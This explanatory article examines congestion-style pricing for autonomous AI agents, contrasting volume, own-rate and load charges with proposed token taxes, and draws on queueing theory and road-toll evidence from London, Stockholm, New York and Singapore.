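# Charging AI agents for how fast they act: congestion-style pricing for autonomous AI

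## What is a charge on the rate of agent actions, and how does it differ from a token tax?

Congestion-style pricing charges for AI agents' activity according to how fast they act, or how crowded things are when they act. It works like a road toll that charges drivers more to enter a busy city center at eight in the morning than to drive the same distance at midnight, when the trip may be free. Most of the AI taxes that legislators and economists proposed in 2026 are based on other measures, such as how much AI a company sells or how much electricity its data centers use. The best known is the token tax, a levy on the tokens that people buy. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models read and write, and AI companies bill by the token.

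### Agents, actions and tokens

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many steps itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one. Suppose someone asks an agent to contest a parking fine. The language model at its core reads the request and writes an instruction, such as to open a web page. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes the next instruction, and the loop continues until the agent has looked up the city's parking rules, downloaded the photograph of the car, and filled in and submitted the appeal form.

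An action is one step that affects something outside the model, such as a web request, a submission or a payment. Drafting three versions of an appeal and discarding two uses tokens but involves no action. The receiving service is the website, agency, court or project that an action reaches.

An agent can use many tokens and take few actions, or the reverse. One agent may read and write a million tokens while working on a hard legal question and then file a single document. Another may spend a few hundred tokens writing a twenty-line program, which then sends a hundred thousand web requests without any further work by the model. A token tax charges the first agent heavily and the second very little, although other people will notice the second agent's activity, not the first's.

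### Making the person who decides bear the cost

Those other people bear an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who neither take part in it nor are paid for it. The standard remedy comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that market prices leave out some of an activity's costs, such as the harm from factory smoke, and that a tax can add them to the price (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). A Pigouvian charge equals the marginal external cost, the cost that one more unit of the activity imposes on others.

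Suppose a public records office answers requests by hand, and each request takes $5 of staff time. An agent's owner could send four requests, worth $12, $8, $4 and $1 to the owner, at a cost of 50 cents each. With no charge, the owner sends all four, because even the last is worth more than 50 cents. The owner gains $23, which is $25 of value minus $2 in sending costs. The office loses $20 of staff time, so the two together are only $3 better off.

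Now suppose the office charges $5 a request. The third and fourth requests are no longer worth sending, so the owner sends only two. These are worth $20, cost the owner $1 to send and take $10 of staff time, which leaves the two parties together $9 better off instead of $3. The $10 in charges doesn't affect this total because it only moves from the owner to the office. A charge of $1 would have stopped only the fourth request and left a joint gain of $7.50. A charge of $15 would have stopped all four, including the two that were worth more than they cost both parties. The benefit therefore depends on getting the price roughly right, and Faivre and Cen note that governments often find the external cost of an activity hard to estimate.

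### Total, speed and load

In the records office, every request costs the staff $5, whether it arrives alone or with a thousand others, so charging per request is enough. But many services have a bottleneck, a shared resource that can process only so much per unit of time, such as a road, a court registry or a human reviewer. Timing then affects the cost, so it matters which of three things the charge is based on.

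Under a volume charge, each action has a constant price *p*, so the total charge depends only on the amount of activity, regardless of when or how fast it happens. Under an own-rate charge, the price per action *p*(*r*ᵢ) rises with *r*ᵢ, the rate at which user or agent *i* acts. Under a load charge, the price per action *p*(*L*) rises with *L*, the combined rate of all users on a shared resource at that moment.

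The last two are easy to confuse, and they can give opposite results. For example, two agents might each send 3,600 requests to the same court website in one day. The night agent sends one per second between 3 and 4 a.m., when almost nobody else is on the site. The all-day agent sends 150 an hour around the clock, so 900 of its requests arrive between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., when lawyers and clerks crowd the site. At invented prices, their owners would owe the following.

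| Charge | Price | Night agent | All-day agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume charge | 0.1 cents per request | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| Own-rate charge | 0.2 cents per request beyond 600 in an hour | $6.00 | $0 |
| Load charge | 1 cent per request during crowded hours | $0 | $9.00 |

A congestion toll on a road is a load charge, because it depends on how full the road is and not on how often a given driver has been making trips. Charging an agent for how fast it acts is an own-rate charge, which has a different justification. A token tax is a volume charge. Unlike the other two, it counts tokens rather than actions and ignores when or how quickly they are used.

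Unlike a charge on the rate of actions or a token tax, a rate limit is a fixed cap on actions per unit of time, with no option to pay for more. Many websites already use one. Whether to use a cap or a price is a separate question from what to measure.

### An early proposal: Slesinsky's letter of 2023

The idea of slowing AI systems down by making them more expensive to use is older than the current tax debate. In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economics blog Marginal Revolution published a reader's letter titled *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)*. Slesinsky proposed a small tax on every call to a language model's API, the interface through which other programs send text to the model and receive its reply. He wanted to discourage people from running models in a loop or letting them "think" while idle.

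Slesinsky's argument in the letter started from how people used the models at the time. In a chat, Slesinsky wrote, "the AI is frozen most of the time". A person can think for as long as they like before sending the next message, an advantage the model doesn't have, and can close the window if they dislike the conversation. But some people had begun to run models in fully automatic mode, which Slesinsky thought was much more dangerous, though not yet as dangerous as experimenting with computer viruses.

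The letter compared the tax to a Tobin tax, the small levy on currency transactions that the economist James Tobin proposed in the 1970s. Such a levy falls mainly on people who trade constantly. At 0.1% per transaction, an investor who moves money abroad and back once a year loses 0.2% of it, while a trader who makes the same round trip on each of 250 trading days pays 50%. A tax on model calls would work the same way. Slesinsky named no amount, but at a tenth of a cent per call, a person who sends 40 messages a day would pay 4 cents a day, and someone running a loop that calls the model every ten seconds would pay $8.64 a day.

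The second proposal in the letter was a minimum reaction time. Slesinsky worried about models responding to events much faster than people do, and in particular about models in a marketplace or forum reacting to one another and setting off a cascade like a "flash crash" in a financial market. The letter said that markets have trading hours and circuit breakers that give investors time to think, but no limits on reaction time. The last point is not quite right, because the American exchange IEX has long delayed incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Social networks sometimes have rate limits. Slesinsky thought a delay at the model's API would be more comprehensive than the safeguards in either markets or social networks.

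The tax depends on how many calls are made, not how fast. The loop pays more than the person because it makes more calls, and 216 people who send 40 messages each would together pay the same $8.64 as the loop. If the loop's owner spread a day's calls over a year, the bill would not change. The delay does address speed, but as a cap rather than a price. It also applies to each exchange separately, so it slows one chain of calls without limiting how many chains someone runs at once. The letter includes both a price and a limit on speed, but it does not propose an own-rate charge, which is a price that rises with speed.

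Slesinsky's letter said the limits would not make AI safe but should reduce some risks better than trying to stop models from becoming more intelligent, because nobody can define machine intelligence well enough to regulate it. Calls and seconds, by contrast, are easy to count. Faivre and Cen similarly argue in favor of AI taxes in general that a price on a measurable activity can change behavior before anyone settles what counts as AI.

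Slesinsky's 2023 letter proposed the tax as a precaution. Slesinsky did not think it was necessary yet, because a call to GPT-4 cost several cents. At three cents a call, a loop calling every ten seconds would have cost about $260 a day, enough to deter most hobbyists. Slesinsky was concerned about what would happen when costs fell, because tax policy takes a long time to make.

Prices have fallen, and a call to a model of GPT-4's quality now costs a small fraction of a cent. Heavy users also no longer read each reply before anything further happens. Companies and programmers set agents to work for hours at a time, often many at once, and look at the result when it is ready. Long runs on the strongest models can still be expensive, so price still restrains people to some extent. But it limits the size of the final bill rather than how fast the agents act, and an owner who can afford a given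 number of calls usually wants them done quickly.

The letter also mentioned that a tax on API calls would not apply to running a smaller model on one's own computer, which was already cheaper than paying for GPT-4. Economists use the term leakage for the movement of a charged activity to a place or system where the charge does not apply. In 2023 the smaller models were too weak for this to matter much, but the gap in the tax's coverage has since widened.

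### The token tax in Congress

By 2026 legislators were proposing taxes on AI, and the purpose had changed. The most concrete token tax is H.R. 10044, which Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on August 6, 2026, with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would tax the use of AI tokens and create a new agency in the Labor Department, the Work Protection Administration. The tax would pay for public jobs in fields such as housing construction, child care and elder care.

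According to the bill summary in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would owe the larger of two amounts each year: a percentage of the fair market value of the tokens it processed, or a percentage of what it received for AI services plus certain transactions with related companies. The rates start at 2% for tokens and 3% for transactions, and rise with unemployment. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports the same starting rates, which apply while unemployment is at 5% or less. The measure of unemployment is U-4, which includes the officially unemployed and people who have given up looking for work because they believe there is none for them.

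Casar explained the double calculation in a New York Times interview that appears in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. Companies currently sell AI by the token, but a company could escape a pure token tax by changing its definition of a token. Taxing the higher of two measures prevents this. It also means that the tax will often depend on revenue rather than tokens. A company that processes $100 million worth of tokens and sells all of them at market price would owe $2 million under the token calculation and $3 million under the revenue calculation, so it would pay $3 million. At the starting percentages, the token calculation gives the higher tax only when the market value of the tokens is more than one and a half times the revenue, as might happen at a company that gives away most of its service.

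The bill also addresses part of the leakage problem. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, so there may be no seller to tax. For these models, the company that deploys the model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from Rep. Greg Casar's office.

These rules don't depend on when or how fast anyone uses the tokens. An agent that makes all its calls in one hour adds as much to the yearly total as an agent that spreads the same calls over the year. The percentage changes with the state of the national labor market, which makes the bill slightly like a load charge, but it would be the same for every token sold that year, including tokens used by agents that cause no congestion.

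This is a reasonable design for Casar's purposes. When asked why Congress should tax an input to business instead of profits, the congressman said that a tax on AI itself would grow as unemployment grows. If AI replaces workers roughly in proportion to how much of it companies buy, the tax should be based on the total amount they buy, and when they use it doesn't matter.

### Other proposals and what they charge for

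The fullest academic defense of the token tax comes from the Oxford researchers Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026). In *Position*, they define it as a surcharge on model use, added at the point of sale as a percentage of the provider's bill. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. This follows the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who argue that tax law should separate final AI services from investment in productive capital. The revenue would go to the country where people use the tokens, including countries that host no large data centers.

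Irwin and colleagues compare the token tax with six alternatives, including a tax on computing operations and a levy on automation. They grade all seven on whether the tax depends on usage, how easily an auditor can check it, and how much it endangers innovation. Usage here means the amount used rather than the speed of use. They are concerned about shrinking tax revenue, stagnant wages, global inequality, and citizens' loss of influence over governments that no longer need their labor, all of which build up over years. The follow-up project described in INET Oxford's October 2026 seminar announcement, *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, aims to simulate a token tax's effects on the British economy.

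When the price of tokens halves, a percentage tax on each token halves too, so it restrains agents less just when they become cheaper to run. A fixed amount per unit, of the kind Slesinsky had in mind, doesn't fall with the price. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed a fixed charge of "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data". According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, the Michigan Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow suggested a fraction of a cent per token. The size of the fraction would matter, since even a hundredth of a cent per token comes to $100 per million tokens.

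Other American proposals tax companies or data centers instead of tokens. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes two of those in the table below, and the others come from Osmonbekov and from Faivre and Cen.

| Who | What the tax would fall on | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Gross receipts of data center operators | Leddy |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | Electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, in data centers above 1 megawatt | Leddy |
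| Virginia lawmakers (approved) | Data center electricity use | Faivre and Cen |
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren | AI companies, in part by their data centers' energy use | Osmonbekov |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: a one-time 50% tax that gives the public shares | Osmonbekov |

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, is the longest catalog of AI tax proposals. It contains ten taxes on data centers, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation and five general tax reforms. The token tax is number 17. The list also includes a robotaxi tax, a tax on surveillance advertising and legal personhood for AI, but none of the 34 names refers to speed, timing or load. Ramzanali wants such taxes to make companies pay their fair share, make data centers bear the costs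 they impose on their neighbors, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check the power of large firms. Ramzanali does not list relieving crowded services, such as a court registry, as an aim.

Dozens of AI taxes have been proposed, but none of those described above is a worked-out charge on the rate of agents' actions. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the discussion jumped to "which tax?" before anyone had settled what lawmakers want to achieve. Most of the sponsors want revenue or compensation for lost jobs, and a volume charge is the natural choice for either aim, so the lack of a rate charge need not be an oversight. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) lists a tax on AI's specific harms as one of three broad options for Congress, and a rate-based charge would belong there. But the harms that have so far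 attracted detailed tax proposals are job losses and the burden of data centers.

The closest example of a charge on rate is a tax on the electricity capacity that data centers reserve, which Faivre and Cen discuss in their survey. They write that the speed, scale and growing autonomy of AI help its harms to spread, but the tax bases they offer as examples are electricity, water, tokens, computing power and profits. For electricity, they distinguish between taxing what a data center uses and taxing the capacity it reserves. A tax on use encourages the operator to use less, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages steadier and more predictable demand. The first is a charge on volume and the second a charge on rate, since a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy and a kilowatt is the speed at which a customer draws it. Ohio already charges for reserved capacity, though through an electricity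 tariff and not a tax. Large data centers there must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

That tariff protects the grid, a bottleneck that the operator's peak demand strains. It would do little for a court registry. A data center's meter measures the combined power use of all its customers, and a short program that floods the registry with filings would draw too little power to show up in the reading.

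## When does the rate of an activity, and not its total, set the harm?

A court registry with spare staff does not need a charge that depends on timing. Such a charge is worth the added complexity only if the same filings do more harm when they arrive close together than when they are spread out, which depends on how harm grows with the registry's load.

### The slope of the harm

Let *r* be the combined rate of all users, in actions per hour, and let *D*(*r*) be the harm per hour that other people suffer at that rate. One more action per hour increases that harm by *D*′(*r*), the slope of *D* at *r*. This is the marginal external cost, so the correct charge per action is *D*′ at the rate where the value of the next action equals the harm it adds.

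At the records office where every request takes $5 of staff time, *D*(*r*) is 5*r* dollars. The curve is a straight line with a slope of $5, so a volume charge of $5 per request is right at any hour.

Suppose instead that *D*(*r*) is *r*²/20 dollars per hour. Ten actions an hour then do $5 of harm an hour, and a hundred do $500. If users take 200 actions at the slow rate, over 20 hours, they do $100 of harm, compared with $1,000 if they take them all in two hours. The correct charge per action is the slope of *D*, *r*/10, which is $1 in the slow hours and $10 in the busy ones, so no constant price can be right in both. The $10 is twice the average harm per action in the busy hours, because each extra action makes all the others in that hour more harmful.

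For some activities, each additional unit does less harm as the rate rises. One more truck bothers people less beside a busy highway than in a quiet village, which is an argument for bunching trucks together. The noise charge per truck should therefore fall as traffic rises.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard example of harm that grows faster than the activity causing it is a crowded road. In 1920, Pigou described two roads between the same towns and argued that a tax on the more crowded one could leave travelers better off. He gave no figures, so suppose 600 carts make the trip each morning. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 20 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every ten carts on it.

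Drivers will crowd onto the short road until it is no faster than the long one, which happens at 400 carts. Everyone then takes an hour, so the short road saves nobody any time. If 200 of its carts moved to the long road, their trips would still take an hour, but the 200 that stayed would take only 40 minutes. Each cart on the short road slows every other cart there by a tenth of a minute, so with 200 carts, each one adds 20 minutes in all to the others' trips. A toll worth 20 minutes of a driver's time can bring about the even split, because it makes the two roads equally attractive when exactly 200 carts use the short one.

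Economists often credit Pigou with inventing the congestion toll in his example of two roads. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) explains that he meant the example to prove that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much even when they harm nobody else. Frank Knight showed in 1924 that it did not prove this. He argued that a private firm that owned the crowded road would set the efficient price by itself. Pigou dropped the example from later editions, and it had little influence until a 1952 collection reprinted Knight's article. McDonald thinks A. A. Walters was the first transport economist to apply the example to tolls, in 1954.

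Walters (1961), in *The Theory and Measurement of Private and Social Cost of Highway Congestion*, later applied the theory to American highways and estimated that efficient prices were generally much higher than what drivers paid. Walters recommended both higher gasoline taxes and special tolls in congested areas. A gasoline tax is roughly a volume charge, since drivers pay it for each mile whether the road is empty or full. The tolls were meant to cover the cost of congestion, which the tax does not reflect.

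### A burst of requests

Delay rises more sharply with the rate of requests at an office with a fixed capacity than it does with the rate of traffic on a road. An office might handle 100 requests a day, working around the clock and in order of arrival. If 300 requests arrive evenly over five days, the office gets 60 a day and no queue forms.

If the same 300 requests arrive evenly over a single day, the office finishes 100 that day and needs two more days to clear the other 200. The backlog averages 100 requests over the three days, so the requests spend 300 request-days waiting, or one day each on average. A volume charge of $1 per request would bring in $300 in both cases, although only this one involves delay.

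If a single agent sends all 300 requests and nobody else uses the office, its owner bears the whole delay, so there is no externality. Suppose members of the public also send 25 requests a day. If the agent spreads its requests over five days, the office gets 85 a day and still has no queue. If it sends them all in one day, the backlog reaches 225 and lasts until the end of the fourth day. By then, 100 requests from the public have gone through the queue, waiting an average of 1.125 days.

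William Vickrey, the economist who did most to develop congestion pricing, gave a rule for how much one arrival in such a queue delays the others. The delay is proportional to the time from when the newcomer gets through the bottleneck until the queue clears (Vickrey 1993, *Principles and Applications of Congestion Pricing*). In the case without the public, an extra request at the very start of the burst goes straight through, but everything behind it finishes slightly later for three days, which adds three request-days of delay for others. An extra request at the end of the first day waits two days itself but delays no others, because none are behind it.

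A price based only on the length of the queue would therefore charge the first arrivals in this burst nothing and the last ones the most, which is the reverse of what it should do. The correct price depends on later arrivals, which an office can estimate for a daily rush but not for an unexpected burst.

### Harms that accumulate

The backlog is a stock, an amount that builds up when more comes in than goes out. The timing of additions matters because the backlog drains within days. Carbon dioxide is also a stock, but a large part of what people emit stays in the air for centuries, and warming depends mainly on the total ever emitted. A factory that burns its yearly fuel in January does almost the same damage as one that burns it evenly through the year. Each extra ton may do more damage as the stock grows, so a carbon tax might need to rise over the decades, but there is no reason to vary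 it by time of day.

Whether the rate or the total sets the harm depends on how quickly the stock drains compared with how far apart the actions could be. Spacing the actions out prevents harm if most of the stock would drain before the next action. If hardly any would, only the total matters, as with carbon dioxide and the job losses that motivate Representative Casar's token tax.

One activity can cause both kinds of harm. Car exhaust contains carbon dioxide, which does harm according to the total emitted, and pollutants that form smog, which do harm according to the rate because wind and rain clear them away. Vickrey wanted the electronic toll to include a pollution charge that varied with the car and the weather at the time and place of driving, so that people would put off less urgent trips on days with bad air. A fuel tax would be enough for the carbon dioxide.

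### Queues below capacity

In the burst example, nobody waits if fewer than 100 requests arrive each day. Real requests arrive irregularly, so queues form even at offices that could handle the average load. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, in which requests arrive at an average rate of *a* per day and a single server can complete an average of *m* per day.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate of *a* per day, and that the office can handle an average of *m* per day. Handling times are assumed to vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The model also assumes that nobody withdraws a request, that the office does not pick out the quick requests to do first, and that the load has been steady for long enough for the averages to settle. Under these assumptions, the average time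 from a request's arrival to its completion is 1/(*m* − *a*) days.

One more request per day raises the average delay by 1/(*m* − *a*)². This increase affects *a* requests a day, so the extra request adds a total of *a*/(*m* − *a*)² days of delay to the others. The following figures are for an office with a capacity of 100 requests a day.

| Requests per day | Average time to completion | Delay that one more request imposes on others |
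|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days | 0.02 days |
| 80 | 0.05 days | 0.2 days |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 0.9 days |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 3.8 days |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 days |

When requests rise from 50 to 95 a day, the load nearly doubles, while the harm from one more request grows 190-fold. At 95 requests a day, people still get their answers in about five hours, so the office may not look badly congested. But each request now adds 19 times as much waiting for the others combined as for its own sender.

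The correct fee is the delay a sender adds for others multiplied by what a day of waiting costs. It excludes the sender's own waiting time, which the sender already bears. Hassin and Haviv derive this fee in their book on the economics of queues, *To Queue or Not to Queue*, and specify that the delay must be measured at the best load, not at the load before anyone charged a fee.

Suppose each request to the office is worth $2.50 to its sender, a day's wait costs the sender $10, and many people might send one. Without a fee, people keep sending requests until the wait costs them the full $2.50, which happens at 96 requests a day and a wait of a quarter of a day. Nobody gains from the office, just as nobody gained from Pigou's short road. At that load, one more request adds six days to the others' total wait, which costs them $60, but a $60 fee would deter everyone from sending requests. The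 best load is 80 requests a day, where one more request adds 0.2 days to the others' total wait, so the fee is $2. Each request is then worth $2 more than its own waiting cost, so the office creates $160 of value a day instead of none.

An office that wanted only to make money would also choose $2 here, as Knight would have predicted. But Hassin and Haviv show that when some senders value their requests more than others do, a profit-seeking office charges more than the correct fee and serves too few people.

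The formula doesn't apply once arrivals reach capacity. With 120 requests a day and room for 100, the backlog grows by 20 a day while the overload lasts, so the average wait never settles. A finite overload has to be worked out like the burst above. Overload may also reduce the capacity itself. Access Magazine's *A Bathtub Model of Downtown Traffic Congestion* compares a city center to a bathtub that drains faster as the water rises to a critical height, then more slowly as it rises further. Past that point, an extra car adds to the queue and also reduces the number of cars that can get out.

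Agents are likely to break the assumption of independent arrivals well before that. A program that sends its requests in clumps, or a thousand agents set to start on the hour, makes arrivals more irregular than the model allows. By a standard approximation, each request at an office that gets 80 a day waits about 0.04 days before anyone starts on it. If the gaps between arrivals vary twice as much as the model assumes, the wait rises to 0.1 days. The figures in the table are therefore probably too low for a service that many agents use.

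Human reviewers who check an AI system's work are a bottleneck of the same kind. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a system that passes difficult tasks to people, and proves that the harm from adding one more task never falls as their backlog grows. The best policy is therefore to pass on tasks more selectively as the backlog grows. Even with no backlog, an added task does a little harm because it may delay one that arrives soon after. The rule suits a steady stream of tasks better than the one-day burst, where the last arrival delayed no one.

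### Why the sender's own speed is the wrong measure

In all these examples, harm depends on the combined rate, *r* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … , and not on each user's share of it. One more action therefore adds the same harm, *D*′(*r*), whoever takes it. A person's only request of the year, sent at the busiest hour, does as much harm as any one of the thousands an agent sends in that hour. The agent does more harm in total because it sends more requests, and under a load charge it already pays for each one.

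A charge that rises with an agent's own rate may even be higher where it should be lower. Suppose 95 requests a day reach the office, 45 from one agent and 50 from fifty different people, and one more request causes 3.8 days of delay in total. If a member of the public sends it, nearly all of that delay falls on other people. If the agent sends it, 1.8 days fall on the agent's other requests and only 2 days on other people. An owner who cares about those other requests has already taken the 1.8 days into account, so the correct charge per request is lower for the agent than for the person. In the standard example, an airline that has an airport to itself bears all the delay its flights cause one another, so it has good reason to schedule them sensibly without any toll.

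The argument weakens if the agent's owner is in no hurry. The 1.8 days then harm nobody, and one more request does 2 days of harm whether the agent or a person sends it. The two charges are then equal, which still gives no reason to charge the agent more. Only a harm that depends on one agent's speed alone, such as acting faster than its owner can intervene, would justify a higher charge.

Briscoe, Woundy and Cooper's *Congestion Exposure (ConEx) Concepts and Use Cases* (2012), a document from the internet's technical standards body, criticizes both of the usual ways of restraining heavy users of home broadband. A limit on each customer's speed holds people back when the network is empty and may not hold them back enough when it is full. A monthly data allowance has the same fault, because it counts every gigabyte equally at any hour. It also penalizes people whose software sends a lot of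 data but gives way whenever others need the capacity.

Briscoe and colleagues propose measuring congestion-volume, the amount of data a customer sends multiplied by the share of data the network is losing at the time. A customer who sends 1 gigabyte while the network loses 0.2% of its traffic has a congestion-volume of 2 megabytes. Sending another 3 gigabytes when the loss is 0.1% adds only 3 megabytes. They wanted network operators to set quotas with this measure, but it would work equally well as the basis of a load charge. Economists had proposed such charges for computers much earlier. MacKie-Mason and Varian (1994), in *Pricing Congestible Network Resources*, worked out the theory for servers, routers and websites.

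### What a varying price can achieve

A toll helps by changing who uses a bottleneck and when, without widening it. Vickrey published the classic model of this in 1969. *The Bottleneck Model* (Small, 2015) explains a version in which all commuters want to reach work at the same time, but only so many can cross the bridge per minute. Some travel early or late to avoid the queue and others put up with it, until nobody can gain by switching. At that point, time in the queue makes up exactly half of the total cost, and the inconvenience of arriving at the wrong time makes up the other half.

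A toll that rises and falls as the queue did can replace the queue. People cross the bridge at the same times as before, but they leave home later and drive straight over. The toll is a transfer, so it doesn't count toward the total cost, which falls by half. Small adds that a casual observer who saw the empty approach road might conclude that the toll was no longer needed.

This particular gain mostly disappears when requests are queueing instead of drivers. A driver in a traffic jam can't do anything else, but an owner can do other things while a request waits, and minds only that the answer is late. Holding the request on the owner's computer until the queue clears doesn't produce the answer any sooner.

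In the earlier example, the agent sent a burst of 300 requests while the public sent 25 a day. If the agent had instead sent 75 a day for four days, the public would not have waited at all, saving 112.5 request-days of delay. But the agent's answers would have arrived later, the last by three-quarters of a day, adding 112.5 request-days of delay for its owner. The office works at the same pace in both cases, so spreading out the requests only moves the delay from the public to the agent's owner.

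Making an agent's owner wait instead of the public is valuable if the owner can wait more easily. An owner who needs the answers by the end of the week loses nothing by waiting. A load charge gives this owner a reason to hold back and lets another owner with a deadline that night pay to go ahead. Small makes a similar point about commuters who differ in how much they mind being early or late. A toll moves the more flexible ones to the edges of the rush hour, which an ordinary queue does not reliably do.

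AI companies already charge less to customers who can wait. OpenAI gives a 50% discount to those who will wait up to 24 hours for an answer, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), which surveys the costs of running agents. The survey argues that a flat price per token cannot reflect the delay that one customer causes another, because two requests with the same number of tokens can cause very different waits depending on when they arrive and how bunched together they are. This supports a load charge for using the AI company's own computers, which the company has good reason to impose. It has much less reason to care about queues at the websites its customers' agents visit.

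Economists disagree about how closely a price must follow the load. Vickrey thought a single peak-hour toll could lose at least half of the possible gain. But *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub, 2026) compared a constant toll with the best varying toll in models of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and New York's toll zone, and found that the constant toll did fairly well. Over the range of conditions the paper considered realistic, the total cost to travelers was at most 8% to 25% above the lowest achievable. For the tolls now in force, it was less than 1% above.

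Part of the disagreement comes from different ways of measuring a toll's performance. In the simple bottleneck model, the best toll halves the total cost, say from 200 to 100. A toll that achieves only half of that reduction leaves the cost at 150, which is 50% above the minimum. The rest of the disagreement comes from public transit. Commuters in the newer models can take a train, and even a constant toll leads some of them to do so. Jalota and colleagues found that the constant toll did worse when the train was much less attractive than the car. People who must file with a particular court have no such alternative, so the more optimistic figures may not apply to them.

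Even so, a constant fee at the bottleneck would probably achieve much of what a varying fee could. This is one reason to use simple volume charges, provided they apply to requests to the crowded service and not to tokens.

Vickrey wanted any varying price to change smoothly, because drivers speed up to beat a sudden increase and dawdle to wait for a decrease. Agents can time their actions far more precisely than drivers. If a court's website charged a cent per request until 4 p.m. and nothing afterward, every agent without an urgent deadline could send its whole day's requests in the first second after four.

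## What do congestion charges and delivery prices charge for, and do they work?

Singapore began charging drivers to enter its center in 1975, so there is half a century of evidence on how people respond to congestion tolls. These tolls are load charges, and better evidence on prices that depend on a customer's own speed comes from delivery companies, which charge more for faster delivery, and electricity suppliers, which bill large customers for their highest rate of power use.

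### What a road toll bills

A congestion toll does not depend on how fast the driver goes. Driving a private car into Manhattan south of 60th Street at 8 a.m., for example, costs $9 whether traffic is slow or fast.

| City | What the driver pays for | How the price varies by time |
|---|---|---|
| London, since 2003 | A day's driving in the zone, now £18 | One price during charging hours |
| Stockholm, trial of 2006 | Each crossing into or out of the center, up to a daily maximum | 10 to 20 kronor on weekdays, free at night and on weekends |
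| New York, since 2025 | The first entry of the day | $9 for a car at peak hours, $2.25 overnight |
| Singapore, since 1998 | Each pass under a gantry | By gantry and half-hour |

London, Stockholm and New York all base their charges on a cordon, a boundary around the city center. This is simple, but it only roughly measures how much a driver uses the streets. A van that circles Manhattan for ten hours pays no more than an identical van that drives to one address and parks.

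New York's taxis instead pay 75 cents per trip, and ride-hailing cars pay $1.50. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) mentions an argument by the economists Michael Ostrovsky and Frank Yang that these amounts are too low, since a taxi trip probably adds as much congestion as a trip in a private car.

Singapore's first scheme was also a cordon. Drivers bought a paper license to enter the center between 7:30 and 9:30 a.m., and so many of them waited until 9:30 that the government extended the hours to 10:15 within two months. The electronic system that replaced the licenses in 1998 charges drivers at gantries on particular roads. The transport authority publishes the prices in advance and reviews them every few months, aiming for speeds of 45 to 65 kilometers per hour on expressways and 20 to 30 on main streets. It raises the price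 if traffic is slower than that.

Singapore's tolls therefore depend partly on the speed of traffic in general, not on the speed of the car being charged. Some drivers sped up or slowed down to catch a lower price, as Vickrey had warned. In response, the authority has since 2003 added five minutes at an intermediate price between some half-hour periods.

A charge per mile, like a gasoline tax, is a volume charge. Britain's government announced a charge of 3 pence a mile for electric cars in late 2025. *Escaping the Ogallala trap*, in Works in Progress, argues that this was politically possible because few voters owned an electric car.

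### A toll that replaces the queue

An example with invented figures shows how large a toll would replace the queue in Vickrey's bottleneck model. Suppose 6,000 drivers want to reach work at exactly 9 a.m. over a bridge that carries 3,000 cars per hour. An hour in the queue costs a driver $20, arriving an hour early costs $10, and arriving an hour late costs $40.

The cars need two hours to cross, and without a toll they cross between 7:24 and 9:24. The first and last drivers meet no queue, but the first is 96 minutes early and the last is 24 minutes late, which costs each of them $16. The driver who arrives exactly on time queues for 48 minutes, which also costs $16. Everyone else has some mix of queueing and arriving early or late that costs the same amount.

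The right toll rises steadily from zero at 7:24 to $16 at 9:00, then falls back to zero by 9:24. Each driver now pays a toll equal to the value of the time they used to spend in the queue. The average toll is $8, so the bridge authority collects $48,000 every morning.

The drivers, however, are no better off. Each still bears a cost of $16, partly in bad timing and partly in tolls, and the authority collects the whole gain. Drivers benefit only if the authority spends the money on something they value, which partly explains why road pricing is unpopular before it starts. The model leaves out people who might take a train or stay at home, and it gives all drivers the same costs. In reality, someone whose time is worth much more than $20 an hour would be glad to pay the toll.

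No city charges this kind of toll, although Singapore comes closest. New York's price is the same from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays, so a commuter's only reason to move a trip from 8 a.m. to 11 a.m. is to avoid traffic. If a flat daytime toll reduces congestion, it must do so mainly by persuading people not to drive in at all.

### The Stockholm trial

Stockholm came closest to running an experiment. The city charged drivers from January 3 to July 31, 2006, then stopped the charge and held a referendum. *Markets for Transport* (Geddes, 2025), citing an evaluation by Jonas Eliasson and colleagues, reports that traffic across the cordon fell by about 20% and time spent in queues fell by 30% to 50%. Queuing time would be expected to fall more than traffic where delay rises steeply with traffic volume.

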